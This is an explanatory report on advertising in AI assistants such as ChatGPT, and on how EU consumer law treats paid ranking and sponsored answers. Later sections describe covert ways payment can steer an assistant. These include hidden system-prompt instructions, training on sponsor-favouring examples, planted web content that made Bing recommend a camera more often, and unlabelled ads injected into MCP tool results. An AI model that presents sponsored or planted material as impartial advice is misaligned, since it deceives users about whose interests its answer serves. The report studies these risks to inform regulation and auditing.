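In 2019 the European Union banned undisclosed advertising and paid ranking in search results, which the FTC had only advised search companies against. *Directive (EU) 2019/2161* (2019) added point 11a to a list of commercial practices that are unfair in all circumstances. It prohibits businesses from providing search results "without clearly disclosing any paid advertisement or payment specifically for achieving higher ranking".

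The list is an annex to the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, the EU's main law against misleading consumers. A directive takes effect through national law, so each member state had to write the ban into its own rules. The Netherlands, for example, put it in its Civil Code.

Point 11a applies to any business that lets consumers search online, including search engines, marketplaces and comparison websites. It covers the ranking of products, which the directive defines as any goods or services, so travel insurance counts.

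### Payments that count

Under the directive's recitals, the introductory notes that help courts interpret it, payment can be indirect, as when a seller accepts a higher commission on each sale in return for a better position. General charges such as listing fees and membership subscriptions don't count as payment for ranking unless they are specifically for raising a seller's rank.

Suppose a comparison site charges insurers 8% commission on each policy, and Larkfield, the invented insurer, agrees to pay 12% for first place. The site has to tell users about that payment. It doesn't have to tell them about the 8% commission if every insurer pays it simply to be listed, so point 11a leaves out much of what the FTC staff called paid inclusion.

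It is less clear how the rules apply if Larkfield pays 12% without asking for anything, and the site's software learns to favour insurers that pay more. The recitals mention compensation schemes that "specifically lead to higher ranking", which could describe this arrangement, but the site could reply that it never sold anyone a position. The same question might arise with an assistant trained or tested to increase revenue.

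The recitals also describe a payment from the seller to the search provider. If Larkfield instead paid a firm to plant favourable articles where an assistant would find them, as in the Chinese cases, point 11a would probably not apply. A regulator would have to use the general rules against misleading advertising.

### A ban without proof of deception

For practices that are not on the list, a European regulator normally has to show that the business was likely to mislead the average consumer and thereby change their decision. Under point 11a, the regulator has to show only that the business provided search results in which someone had paid for an advertisement or a higher rank, and did not clearly disclose this.

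Several arguments from the American debate would therefore not excuse a breach of point 11a. Microsoft's claim that consumers already assumed all search results were for sale could matter under the FTC's test, but not under point 11a. A restaurant app also could not escape the ban by showing that its users behaved in much the same way whether or not the ads were easy to recognise.

The Dutch consumer and competition regulator, the ACM, explains in its *Rules regarding the ranking of search results* that unclear disclosure of paid ranking is misleading under all circumstances, just like no disclosure. That should help against faint labels. But the ban in point 11a does not specify a label's colour, size or wording, so a company and a regulator can still disagree about whether small black letters are clear.

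When authorities in several countries act together against a widespread infringement, the maximum fine must be at least 4% of the company's annual turnover in those countries, or at least €2 million if they cannot establish the turnover. Consumers harmed by an unfair practice must also have access to remedies such as compensation or, where relevant, ending a contract.

The UK left the EU before member states had to apply point 11a. Its own rules are in the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, which combines a list of banned practices with general rules against misleading consumers, much as EU law does. The Competition and Markets Authority's *Unfair commercial practices guidance* explains these rules. Parliament added fake reviews to the list but does not seem to have added undisclosed paid ranking. A British case would therefore probably depend on the general rules, under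 which the regulator would have to show a likely effect on consumers' decisions.

### Explaining the ranking

The 2019 directive also covers rankings that nobody has paid to change. A business that lets consumers search for products from different sellers must explain the main parameters that determine the order of the results, and how much each matters relative to the others. The explanation must be directly and easily accessible from the results page.

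The business doesn't have to reveal its algorithm or explain each search. A comparison site could write that price matters most, followed by customer ratings and then commission. The traveller would learn that commission affects the ranking, but not whether it put Larkfield first today. GoTo disclosed much more by printing the bids.

Search engines are exempt from this duty because a separate 2019 regulation already required them to publish a similar description. An assistant's operator would find it difficult to comply with either requirement, since many things besides a ranking formula can affect the order of insurers in an answer. The operator could at least disclose whether payment is one of the parameters.

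### Marking and archiving advertisements

The European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022), or DSA, regulates online intermediaries. Article 26 requires that, for each advertisement, users can tell in real time that it is an advertisement, on whose behalf it appears and who paid for it. The advertiser and the payer can differ, for instance when an agency pays for a client's campaign.

The article applies to online platforms, which are services such as social networks and marketplaces that store and publish material for their users. It does not mention search engines.

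Article 39 requires very large platforms and very large search engines to keep a public, searchable archive of their advertisements. Each ad must stay there until a year after the service last showed it. According to the law firm Freshfields, an entry must include the content of the ad, such as the name of the product or brand.

The four duties therefore apply to different groups of companies:

| Rule | Duty | Who has to follow it |
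|---|---|---|
| Point 11a | Disclose ads and payment for rank in search results | Any business offering consumers online search |
| 2019 directive, ranking parameters | Explain what determines the order of products | Businesses offering search across different sellers, except search engines |
| DSA, Article 26 | Mark each ad and name the advertiser and payer | Online platforms |
| DSA, Article 39 | Keep a public archive of ads | Very large platforms and very large search engines |

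A researcher can use the archive to look up who paid for an advertisement on a very large search engine, but Article 26 does not entitle the person viewing the ad to that information when they see it. Point 11a fills part of this gap by requiring the search engine to disclose that the item is paid for.

The European Commission's *Study on "Online advertising at the crossroads of different regulatory frameworks"* (2026) gives some reason to doubt how much the DSA has achieved so far. It found that the Act had not made it clearer whether large platforms' safeguards stop their advertising systems from harming people. The finding is not limited to ad archives, but a list of ads cannot show whether users understood them.

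### ChatGPT as a search engine

On August 31, 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act. The Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* gives January 2027 as the deadline for meeting the additional duties, which apply to services with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* page reports about 185.6 million such users for ChatGPT's search features in the six months to the end of September.

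OpenAI is extending ChatGPT's advertising to Europe, so it will have to set up an archive of the ads and cover its advertising system in its assessment of ChatGPT's risks. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) points out that it is still uncertain how the designation applies to ordinary conversations. ChatGPT searches the web before only some of its answers, and the Commission calls it a "hybrid service".

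Commentators disagree about how much of ChatGPT the decision covers. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, argues that it covers information retrieval but not the chat function. Vermeulen and Lemoine say the decision does not appear to separate the two. They also suggest that the chat function could count as a "related system", whose risks OpenAI would have to assess along with those of search. This seems reasonable, because the same model writes the answer in both cases and users may not notice whether it searched.

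But settling the question under the DSA would not decide how point 11a applies, because the DSA regulates ChatGPT as a service, while point 11a concerns a particular set of search results. The 2019 directive does not define "search results".

### Three sponsored answers

Suppose the traveller asks ChatGPT for a good insurer and gets an unpaid answer, with a card below it showing Larkfield's name and the word "Sponsored". The card is an advertisement, but it is not part of the ranking because it does not change which insurers the answer names or their order. A court might or might not treat the card and the answer together as search results, but a clear label would satisfy point 11a either way. From January, OpenAI would also have to include the card in its archive. European law handles this case well enough because the card resembles a search ad.

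Suppose there is no card, but Larkfield has paid to be first among the three insurers in the answer. The order of the insurers fits the directive's definition of ranking, the "relative prominence" a business gives to products, whatever technology it uses, and the payment is specifically for a higher position. If the assistant searched the web first, the list closely resembles search results, and failing to disclose the payment would probably breach point 11a.

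If the model produced the list without searching, the operator could argue that there were no search results. I doubt a regulator would accept that argument, since the traveller asked the same question and got the same kind of list. The directive's rule on ranking parameters also describes a query as a keyword, phrase "or other input", which easily includes a question typed to an assistant. But that wording is in a different provision, so the operator could still dispute whether it applies.

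A suitable disclosure is not hard to write. The European Commission's *Key principles for comparison tools* (2017) recommended the words "advertising" or "promoted link" whenever a commercial relationship affected the default ranking, and recommended letting users rank the offers impartially, for instance by price. An assistant could put "paid for first place" after Larkfield's name and offer to rank the insurers again without the payment's influence. The traveller could easily check the label against the list, but would have to rely on the operator to remove the influence from the new ranking.

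The paid place may also be an advertisement under the DSA, but this is less certain. The Act defines an advertisement as information that promotes someone's message and that a platform shows in return for payment specifically for promoting that information. Larkfield's entry might qualify, but the operator could argue that it sold a position in its own answer, which contained no message from Larkfield. If the operator were right, the payment might never appear in the archive.

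Point 11a applies least clearly when the traveller hasn't asked for an insurer. Suppose they ask how to prepare for a first skiing holiday, and the assistant, along with advice about boots and lessons, suggests insurance "such as Larkfield's". That answer is hard to call a search result. Larkfield is also the only insurer mentioned, so there is no visible ranking that places it above others.

A regulator could reply that naming one company and leaving out all the others gives it the greatest possible prominence. Recital 52 of the Digital Markets Act (2022), a competition law for the largest technology companies, supports a broad reading of ranking, since it covers voice results and cases where the service presents only one result. But that recital concerns companies that favour their own products, and the 2019 directive has no similar wording about single results.

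The mention is certainly advertising in the everyday sense. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive has long banned paid promotion disguised as editorial content in the media, and a regulator might try to treat the assistant's advice as such content. Otherwise, the regulator would have to use the general rule against hiding a commercial purpose. It would then have to show that the concealment was likely to affect the average consumer's decision, even though this sponsorship is the hardest of the three for a user to notice.

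The rules also do not clearly cover payment to omit a rival. If Larkfield pays to remove a rival that would have been listed first, Larkfield moves up, and the payment arguably bought a higher ranking. If the rival would have been listed below Larkfield, removing it leaves Larkfield's position unchanged, but the traveller still loses a cheaper choice.

### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

On November 11, 2026, the European Commission proposed replacing the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive with a regulation that would apply directly in every member state. The *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) would keep the directive's substance, including its list of banned practices. Parliament and the Council have not yet taken positions, and the rules would apply only 12 months after the act entered into force.

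The change from a directive to a regulation would matter for enforcement because, as the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains, the Commission can enforce only directly applicable rules. Under the proposal, it could investigate some widespread infringements itself and fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. A company that sponsors answers across Europe would then face a single investigator and a much larger potential fine.

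The proposal would also prohibit online interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. Unlike a similar rule in the DSA, this would apply to every business with an online interface, so it would not matter whether an assistant counted as a platform or a search engine. It could cover the skiing advice if a regulator accepted that a sponsored sentence is part of how the operator designs or runs the interface. That reading is far from certain, because the drafters seem to have had features such as buttons and menus in mind.

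The proposal is more specific about paid promotion by influencers, and would require each communication to carry the word "advertisement" or the phrase "commercial collaboration". The definition refers to businesses that use their popularity among their audience, which doesn't fit an assistant very well. But labelling each message separately would work well for an assistant.

*Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) lists AI agents among the subjects that still need examination. The proposal would let the Commission add deceptive designs to the list of banned practices, so the Commission might not need another full law to deal with AI agents. It could try to add undisclosed payment inside a generated answer, although, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, disputes are likely over how much of such a ban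 the legislature has to decide.

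## Ads in ChatGPT and other assistants

OpenAI announced on January 16, 2026 that it would test ads in ChatGPT. Two days earlier, Google had insisted that it had no current plans for ads in its assistant, Gemini (Goldman, 2026, *ChatGPT tests ads as a new era of AI begins*). OpenAI's test began in the United States on February 9, for logged-in adults on the free plan and on Go, the cheapest paid plan.

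OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) gives cost as the main reason for running ads. Free and cheap plans need a lot of computing, and ads help pay for it. Users who dislike ads can buy a more expensive plan, or stay on the free one and accept fewer messages a day.

At first only large companies could advertise in ChatGPT. Each brand in the first group committed at least $200,000, according to Forrester's *What Consumers Actually Think About Ads In ChatGPT* (2026). In May OpenAI opened the system to small businesses with a self-service tool, Ads Manager. The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* reported 20,000 advertisers in late August and more than 100,000 by October 21. GoTo took about two years to pass 25,000 advertisers.

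By August 11, the ads had also spread abroad to the United Kingdom, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* gives a total of 89 countries on October 21. The Information reported 83, but its figures of 63 countries in September and 26 new ones add up to 89.

By August 31 the ads were earning at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). That is less than a dollar a year for each of ChatGPT's billion or more weekly users. Many of those users never see an ad, because they subscribe, are under 18 or live where OpenAI doesn't sell them. Even so, OpenAI probably has a good deal of room to show more ads or charge more for them.

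### How ChatGPT chooses an ad

Larkfield, the invented insurer, would first write a headline and a short description, add an image and a link to its website, and set a maximum bid. OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, a guide for advertisers, recommends starting at $3 to $5 for campaigns charged by the click. Larkfield could also supply context hints, which describe the conversations, topics or keywords that suit its ad, such as "planning a ski trip". A hint is looser than one of GoTo's keywords because it doesn't guarantee that the ad will compete in any particular conversation.

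An advertising agency could manage Larkfield's budget, bids and artwork. But OpenAI's own system decides where every ad appears, as OpenAI's *New ways to buy ChatGPT ads* explains.

When the traveller asks ChatGPT for a good insurer, one system writes the answer while another looks for an ad. OpenAI described the ad system in October, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) summarises how it works. The system turns the conversation into search queries and into embeddings, lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together. It then searches for ads with nearby embeddings. This could match Larkfield to "we're off to Chamonix in February", even if its ad contains none of those words. A language model trained for the job also reads the conversation and suggests candidate ads.

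Software then checks whether each candidate ad is eligible and relevant and whether users are likely to engage with it. It applies the advertiser's targeting and OpenAI's policies, removes duplicates, and holds back campaigns that are spending their budgets too fast.

The language model selected Larkfield as a candidate, but an auction determines the winner and the price. OpenAI uses a relevance-weighted second-price auction, the kind Google introduced in 2002. In February, OpenAI had told users only that it would show them the most relevant ad first, and did not mention the role of bids.

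A final check drops an ad that seems inappropriate or arrives too late. If Larkfield's ad passes, ChatGPT shows it in a card below the answer, with the company's name and logo. A separate model writes a neutral introduction to the ad.

If the traveller has left personalisation on, the system may also use past chats and earlier reactions to ads to choose which ad to show. The traveller can turn personalisation off, delete the stored data, look through a history of ads, and ask why a particular ad appeared. The defaults and options depend partly on the country.

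Advertisers on ChatGPT learn much less than advertisers on GoTo did. *OpenAI Isn't Planning Prompt-Level Reports For ChatGPT Ads* (Southern, 2026) reported that OpenAI's system matches ads to queries it writes itself, which advertisers cannot see, and that OpenAI has no plans to report results for individual prompts. Larkfield gets totals, such as the number of views and clicks.

Keeping conversations from advertisers protects a traveller's privacy, because a conversation about a holiday may mention a divorce or a debt, which an insurer should not read about. But it also means nobody outside OpenAI can see how the system matches ads to conversations.

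*ChatGPT Ads Go Beyond Banners to Become "Conversational"* (Choi, 2026) reports that OpenAI is also adding model-written introductions that adapt an ad's wording to the conversation. If the answer has just explained why skiers need cover for mountain rescue, Larkfield's card could open with mountain rescue. That would make the ad more useful, but also make it read like the answer's next paragraph. The traveller would then have to rely more on the label and the edge of the card to see where the advice stopped.

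### What outsiders can check

OpenAI promises that ads "do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you" and says it optimises answers for what is most helpful to the user.

The October description partly supports this. The advertising services, models and code are separate from the system that writes answers, so the auction should have no direct way of putting Larkfield's name into the text. The practical benefit EconoTimes reports is that a fault in the ad system doesn't delay the answer. The separation also makes accidental influence on the answer less likely.

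It can't rule out influence that happens earlier, when OpenAI trains a model or chooses between two versions of it. Suppose one version gives slightly vaguer advice about insurance, so more travellers click on the card for details. If OpenAI preferred that version because it earned more, advertising would have changed the answers even though no advertiser had altered them. Brin and Page worried about much the same incentive in 1998. There is no evidence that OpenAI has trained or chosen a model this way, and its promise seems to forbid it. But *OpenAI’s New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, points out that users cannot check for subtle favouritism without access to the training data or the fine-tuning (later training that shapes a model's behaviour).

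Outsiders can at least check for a cruder kind of favour, such as citing advertisers in answers. The search marketing software company SE Ranking ran more than 50,000 commercial prompts and recorded the ads. Its *ChatGPT shows ads on 1 in 4 commercial queries* reports that the answer did not cite the advertiser in 96.37% of placements, so buying an ad evidently doesn't routinely lead to a citation.

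The figure is limited evidence because an answer can recommend Larkfield without citing its website. The other 3.63% is also hard to interpret without knowing how often ChatGPT would have cited the same companies if they had never advertised.

A better test would put the same question many times to free accounts that have ads and free accounts that have turned them off. Paying subscribers would make a poor comparison group because they may get a different model. If the accounts with ads named Larkfield in 34% of answers and those without named it in 30%, the researcher would need a little over 2,000 answers from each group to have a good chance of distinguishing that gap from luck. The test would miss any bias that OpenAI had trained into the model, because that bias would affect both groups.

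OpenAI said in March that ads had not affected its measures of consumer trust. This is little evidence that ChatGPT's answers are independent of the ads, since people who can't see a slight bias in an answer have no reason to trust it less.

OpenAI's promises about where ads appear are easier to check. In February it said that ads were not eligible to appear near sensitive or regulated topics such as health, mental health and politics. SE Ranking later found ads on 28.69% of its healthcare prompts in ChatGPT, against 2.64% in AI Mode, the part of Google Search where a model writes the answer. The conflict may be smaller than it appears, because OpenAI's rule described the initial test and SE Ranking's healthcare prompts could include questions that aren't sensitive, such as the price of vitamins. Still, a user who read the rule in February would probably not have expected ads on more than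 a quarter of healthcare prompts.

About one ad in seven was unrelated to the prompt, and for prompts about relationships or about news and politics, more than half were off-topic. A traveller asking about insurance is unlikely to mistake a meal-kit ad for part of the advice, so the risk of confusion may rise as ads become better matched.

### An audit with simulated users

The first detailed academic study of these ads, *The Beginning of ChatGPT Ads*, came out on August 5, 2026. Emma Lurie, Ro Encarnación, Sorelle Friedler and Danaë Metaxa ran a sock puppet audit, which uses invented users to test a system from the outside. Communicate Online's *ChatGPT’s first Ads reveal who is seeing them* reports that the researchers created 91 accounts to represent people of different incomes and racial or ethnic groups, using the characteristics of real neighbourhoods.

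The accounts held more than 127,000 conversations based on 335 prompts, or roughly 1,400 per account. The researchers collected 3,602 ads from 191 advertisers, fewer than three ads per hundred conversations. SE Ranking found a much higher rate, 26%, but used only commercial prompts.

Lurie and her colleagues found that retailers and information businesses together supplied about 57% of the ads, and that most ads promoted a company in general rather than one product. The ads were clearly separate from the text of the answers, which is independent evidence for OpenAI's claim about layout. This doesn't test answer independence, because an answer can favour an advertiser even when the ad is in its own box below.

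They also found that accounts with lower incomes were more likely to get ads, whatever their race. The odds of an ad fell by about 2% for every extra $1,000 of median household income. This effect compounds, so the odds would fall by nearly two-thirds between a neighbourhood with an income of $40,000 and one with $90,000. If an account from the poorer neighbourhood saw an ad in 4% of its conversations, one from the richer neighbourhood would see an ad in about 1.5%.

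This estimate is rough, partly because the published odds ratio of 0.98 is rounded. The unrounded value could be anywhere from 0.975 to 0.985, so a $50,000 difference in income could mean odds from 28% to 47% as high. The estimate also assumes that each $1,000 has the same effect at every level of income.

The cause is unknown. Advertisers might have targeted particular places or people, the ad system might have assigned a higher value to some audiences, or the simulated accounts might have had different kinds of conversations. The study doesn't show that OpenAI set out to target poorer users. Race had no statistically significant effect, but the researchers warned that their sample was too small to settle that question. They had many conversations but only 91 accounts, and the number of accounts limits comparisons between groups.

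Simulated users also differ from real ones, who may have years of chat history. The researchers collected the ads during what they called the first phase, before OpenAI announced formats that involve more than a card.

### From "Sponsored" to "Ad"

When ChatGPT's ads began, the word "Sponsored" appeared at the top left of the ad box. In late June, less than five months later, Search Engine Roundtable's *ChatGPT Ads Drops Sponsored Label For Ad Label* (2026) reported that OpenAI had changed the label to "Ad" and moved it to the right side of the individual ad. Brodie Clark, a search marketer, had noticed the change, and Search Engine Roundtable reproduced it. The publication thought the change was a test of the kind Google often runs.

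The new word, "Ad", is short and plain, and probably no worse than "Sponsored". People behaved much the same with either label in the experiments with real search engines and with Zomato's restaurant app, though neither experiment changed the label's position.

The label's new position is harder to defend. In 2013 the FTC staff advised search companies to put the label above an ad or in the upper left-hand corner of a block of ads. The original design followed that advice, but the June design departs from it by putting the label on the right. People who read English start at the left, so the traveller is likely to read Larkfield's name and headline first and may never look across to the label.

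OpenAI could answer that the FTC staff allowed any method that users notice and understand, and that a card below an answer already looks different from the answer. When a box contains several ads, labelling each one also saves users from having to work out how many a single heading covers. These points are reasonable, but they would be more convincing with evidence about how many users recognise the card as an ad. A company that runs such tests could easily publish the results.

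OpenAI's incentives are now close to Google's. By August, campaigns that paid by the click or aimed at a result such as a sale made up the majority. Advertisers who aim at a sale may still pay by the click, so a label that people overlook can bring OpenAI more money. Google took about 12 years to drop coloured backgrounds, while ChatGPT's label stopped appearing at the top left during its first summer. One change does not establish a trend, but saving screenshots now, as Edelman did with Google's old pages, would help anyone who wants to track later changes.

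### Sponsored Agents and visual ads

On September 16 OpenAI announced a test of Sponsored Agents. According to OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI*, a user who clicks an ad can start a conversation with an agent that the business sponsors. Choi reports that the test involves some American advertisers and that users can ask the agent about a product's specifications and uses and go on to the company's website. OpenAI says it clearly labels the conversation as advertising and keeps it separate from ChatGPT's answers and the user's earlier chat.

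A conversation with a sponsored agent is in one respect easier to label than a sponsored sentence would be, because the whole conversation is an ad. If the traveller clicks on Larkfield's card and asks whether the policy covers skiing accidents, all the answers come from Larkfield's side, and one notice can cover them. The closest precedent is the infomercial, for which the FTC required the notice to be shown more than once. A traveller who has asked a sponsored agent ten questions may also need a reminder, especially just before buying.

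The format still lets an advertiser hold a conversation with the customer, which no search listing did. In April, The Next Web (2026) described the planned conversational ads as a dialogue that mimics what people came to ChatGPT for, and suggested that they might blur the line between paid and unpaid content more effectively than anything Google or Meta had tried. The traveller is used to an assistant that will name a cheaper rival when asked. The sponsored agent may look and write the same way, but its advertiser has no reason to have it name one. A label can tell the traveller who is paying, but it can't easily convey that the answer to "Is there anything better?" is no longer impartial.

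The FTC staff asked companies to use the same term for all their ads. If an assistant labels a card "Ad" and the conversation it opens "Sponsored", some people will assume the words mean different things.

Visual ads followed in October. OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) shows two phone screens where ads from an invented grocer, with pictures and "Learn more" buttons, appear while ChatGPT generates an image. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that OpenAI would test the ads in the United States later that month with a first group of advertisers, label them clearly, and keep them separate from the generated image.

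The label matters more than usual when an ad appears while the user is waiting for an image. If someone asks for a picture of a dinner table, the first picture they see is the ad, which may well show a dinner table too. Most people who mistook the ad for their image would realise when their own appeared. Until then, they have only the label and the frame to identify the ad, because there is no finished answer above it.

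So far OpenAI has kept all these formats outside the answer, but it has said it will explore "more native ways" for businesses to interact with consumers in ChatGPT. In advertising, "native" usually describes ads that match the material around them and therefore need labels.

### Google, Microsoft and Anthropic

ChatGPT was not the first assistant with ads. Forrester points out that Microsoft was already running them in its assistant, Copilot.

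As of spring 2026, Google had put ads in its AI search features but not in its assistant, Gemini. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026), a paper on sponsored recommendations, reports that ads appeared in AI Overviews, the generated summaries above some search results, on desktop computers in May 2025 and that Google had added eleven countries by December. In AI Mode, SE Ranking found ads on 29.45% of commercial queries, slightly more than in ChatGPT, according to Search Engine Land. Google had not ruled out ads in Gemini, Search Engine Land (2026) noted.

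A traveller who asks both AI Mode and Gemini for a good insurer may get very similar answers, with ads only in AI Mode. The difference makes some sense given what users expect. AI Mode is part of Google Search, which has carried ads for more than two decades. Gemini's users have known only unpaid answers, so Google would face the same problem as AltaVista in 1999 if it introduced ads there without much warning. ChatGPT's users had also known only unpaid answers, and OpenAI dealt with this by announcing the ads more than three weeks before they appeared.

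Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, decided against ads and publicized that decision. In early February, just before the Super Bowl, it released a campaign with the line "Ads are coming to AI. But not to Claude." The four films were titled "Betrayal", "Deception", "Treachery" and "Violation", so the campaign's argument was about trust. The campaign was also marketing against a competitor, OpenAI, which had already promised to keep its ads out of ChatGPT's answers.

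The two companies' arguments address different questions. OpenAI argues that ads let more people use a better assistant without paying, which is true for anyone who can't afford a subscription. Anthropic's campaign was about how far people can believe an assistant that has advertisers to please. Both could be right, and the audit's finding on income makes the trade-off harder, because the people who would gain most from free access may also see the most ads.

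A policy of refusing all ads is easier to check, at least in part, than a promise that ads won't influence answers. If a labeled ad appeared in Claude, users would know that the policy had changed. But a hidden payment would be as hard to detect in Claude as anywhere else. The policy could also change, as Google's policy on paid inclusion did.

### Paying to be in the pool

Assistants have several arrangements that look a little like paid inclusion, and the resemblance depends on what the payment changes.

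A merchant feed, or product feed, is a software-readable file that lists a seller's products with their prices and stock. In August, OpenAI described product feeds as one of the tools available to advertisers. American sellers on Shopify, which provides software for online shops, can run ChatGPT ads through an app that draws on their existing catalogue, and since September 23 the app has also been available in other countries where ChatGPT carries ads. The feed here only helps to fill the card below the answer, which is ordinary paid placement in a separate ad unit, so a label on the card is enough to disclose it.

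An advertiser's product feed would become paid inclusion if the assistant also used it for unpaid answers and only advertisers could submit one. Advertisers' information would then probably be more current. If Larkfield, an advertiser, cut its price on Monday, its feed could update the assistant within the hour, while a rival would have to wait for a crawler to revisit its website. The assistant would then describe Larkfield as cheaper, perhaps wrongly, even though no one had changed a ranking formula. Lycos gave its paying sites a similar advantage in 2002. Letting every seller submit a feed for free would remove the problem.

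With checkout fees, the seller pays the assistant's operator a share of each sale completed inside the chat. If every insurer pays the same fee and the fee doesn't affect the answer, it is a cost of doing business, like the charge a shop pays to accept cards. But if only some insurers offer checkout in the chat, the operator earns nothing when the traveller picks one of the others. A rule that favoured insurers with checkout could be convenient for the traveller and also raise the operator's income, and an outsider would find it hard to tell which was the reason for it. The same difficulty arises with commissions under the European rules on paid ranking. A sensible disclosure would state next to the recommendation which sellers the operator earns money from and which it doesn't.

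Under a content licence, an AI company pays a publisher for the right to use its articles. The publisher hasn't paid to be included, so the arrangement doesn't fit the FTC staff's definition of paid inclusion. A licence can still affect which documents the assistant reads. If the assistant draws mostly on licensed newspapers, its answer may leave out a good review published elsewhere. A licence would come closer to paid inclusion if the publisher accepted a lower fee in return for more citations, because the publisher would in effect be paying for those citations.

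Commercial influence can also pass through a source that the operator has no deal with. SE Ranking found that a single comparison site, BestMoney, bought at least 13.56% of the ChatGPT ads in its data. Comparison sites often earn commission from the companies they list. A label on the ad shows that the comparison site paid for it, but not who paid the comparison site. Users also wouldn't learn who paid the site if the assistant simply repeated its ranking.

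The clearest current case is advertising in the tools that assistants use. Many assistants connect to outside services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard that lets a model request information, such as flight times or product data, from a program called an MCP server. *Ads for Agents* (2026) measured ads that MCP servers had put in the text they send back to the model. These are ads in actual use, whereas most research on sponsored answers relies on ads and prompts that the researchers wrote.

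An ad in a tool's results, like paid inclusion, adds paid material to what the assistant draws on, but the traveller never sees those results. If a travel tool returned nine insurers' prices along with an ad for Larkfield, the assistant might ignore the ad, mention it as an ad, or repeat its claims as part of the advice. The tool's owner would have been paid for the ad, and the assistant's operator might not know about it. Even an operator that refuses all advertising, or keeps its own ads in a card, could pass on someone else's.

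*Ads for Agents* describes one design that fetches ads through a tool and tags them in the text the model receives, so that the model can tell them from ordinary data. Because the model reads this tag first, unlike a search label, which people see directly, it helps the user only if the model repeats it in the answer.

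## How payment can change the answer itself

An ad in a tool's results is one of several ways payment can influence an assistant's answer. In *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, Qiu and Mei (2026) measure the commercial influence of all of them as the probability that an assistant recommends a product when someone has intervened for commercial reasons, minus the probability that it would have recommended the product anyway. This measure doesn't depend on where anything appears on the screen, so it covers a sponsor that buys a sentence in the answer as well as one that changes which web pages the assistant reads.

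When Qiu and Mei surveyed the major assistants in May 2026, the companies that sold ads described them as labelled units separate from the generated answer, like ChatGPT's cards. Google also allowed ads within an AI Overview in some countries, but they still appeared as ads. No company had disclosed an auction for places in the generated text. Most of the evidence on sponsorship within answers therefore comes from experiments and proposals. The main exceptions are planted web pages and ads in tools' results, where someone other than the assistant's operator receives the money.

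### Training the model

An operator could train its model on examples that favour a sponsor. Larkfield, the invented insurer, might pay for a few thousand sample conversations in which the best answer names Larkfield. The model would then recommend Larkfield more often without being instructed to. The traveller would see an ordinary answer, and even the operator could not identify which sentence the training had changed. A label could say only that Larkfield had paid to influence the model. The effect could also outlast the contract, because the operator could remove it only by retraining the model or going back to an older version.

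There is no public evidence that anyone has sold changes to the answer itself. The closest research, *NaiAD* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, 2026), presents a set of 58,999 answers with ads written into them, built for training models to write such answers. Language models wrote nearly all of them, and 623 came from sponsorship segments in YouTube videos. Models trained on the better examples scored higher on both helpfulness and advertising value.

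That training teaches the model to find what Zhang and colleagues call a "logical bridge" between a question and whichever advertiser it is given, rather than to favor one brand. One type of bridge works through emotion. If a nervous beginner asks how to stop worrying about a skiing holiday, the answer might move from worry to peace of mind, and then to Larkfield's policy. The operator knows which advertiser it supplied, so it could label Larkfield's name. But the sentences about worry are also part of the advertisement, and the reader would see the label only after reading them.

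A model can also favour a company's product when nobody has paid for the preference. Free Systems' *The Quiet Bundling* tested which company's software kit coding agents would use when they needed to call an AI model. Claude chose the kit from its own maker, Anthropic, more than 80% of the time, and OpenAI's Codex chose OpenAI's almost always. When the testers told each agent that the rival's product was better, Codex mostly switched and Claude did not. The test doesn't show where the preferences came from, and a model trained on more of its own maker's documentation might acquire one without anyone intending it. An auditor who found that a model favoured Larkfield would likewise struggle to show that payment was the cause.

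### Adding a line to the system prompt

Changing the system prompt is much easier. The operator could add "favour Larkfield where suitable" in the morning and delete it in the evening, or include it only for some users. The traveller would learn of the instruction only if the answer mentioned it.

Users are also unlikely to notice a general decline in the answers, since *Ads that Talk Back* (2024) found that prompting models to include ads lowered their performance by only about 2% on certain benchmarks. An operator could have its software add "Sponsored" whenever an answer named Larkfield, but what the label would mean there is less clear. No major assistant is known to have such an instruction for advertisers. A booking site that runs its own assistant has an obvious motive to use one, since it may earn more from some sales than others.

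### Changing what the assistant reads

An operator could sell places among the documents its software fetches. If Larkfield bought one, the model would use its page as evidence, and the traveller would see an answer that appeared to rest on research. A link to the page would show the source but not that Larkfield had paid for the page to be included.

Outsiders can already influence this material without the operator's help, as the Chinese trade in planted articles shows, and the operator can't label payments it doesn't know about. Qiu and Mei cite an experiment in which altered web content made Bing 2.5 times as likely to recommend a camera. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* found that models favour some sources over others, which affects the information they present, so a planted article could be worth more on a site that the model favours.

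Tool owners are better placed to disclose their ads, but they label few of them. *Ads for Agents* examined 101,363 openly accessible MCP addresses in November 2026 and found evidence of advertising on 579 (0.57%). Of the 6,499 ads returned by test queries, only 9.3% had an explicit sponsored label. Another 42.2% gave none of the five kinds of information the researchers looked for, such as the advertiser's name or the reason for choosing the ad. Advertising may be more common on servers that require a login, which the researchers could not test.

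*Ads for Agents* proposes that every paid item should carry a separate data field naming the advertiser and the commercial relationship, which the assistant's app could show to the user regardless of what the model wrote. That should work well if the tool returns nine insurers and the app displays them as nine items. It works less well if the model repeats the claim in Larkfield's ad that skiers need mountain rescue cover but doesn't mention Larkfield.

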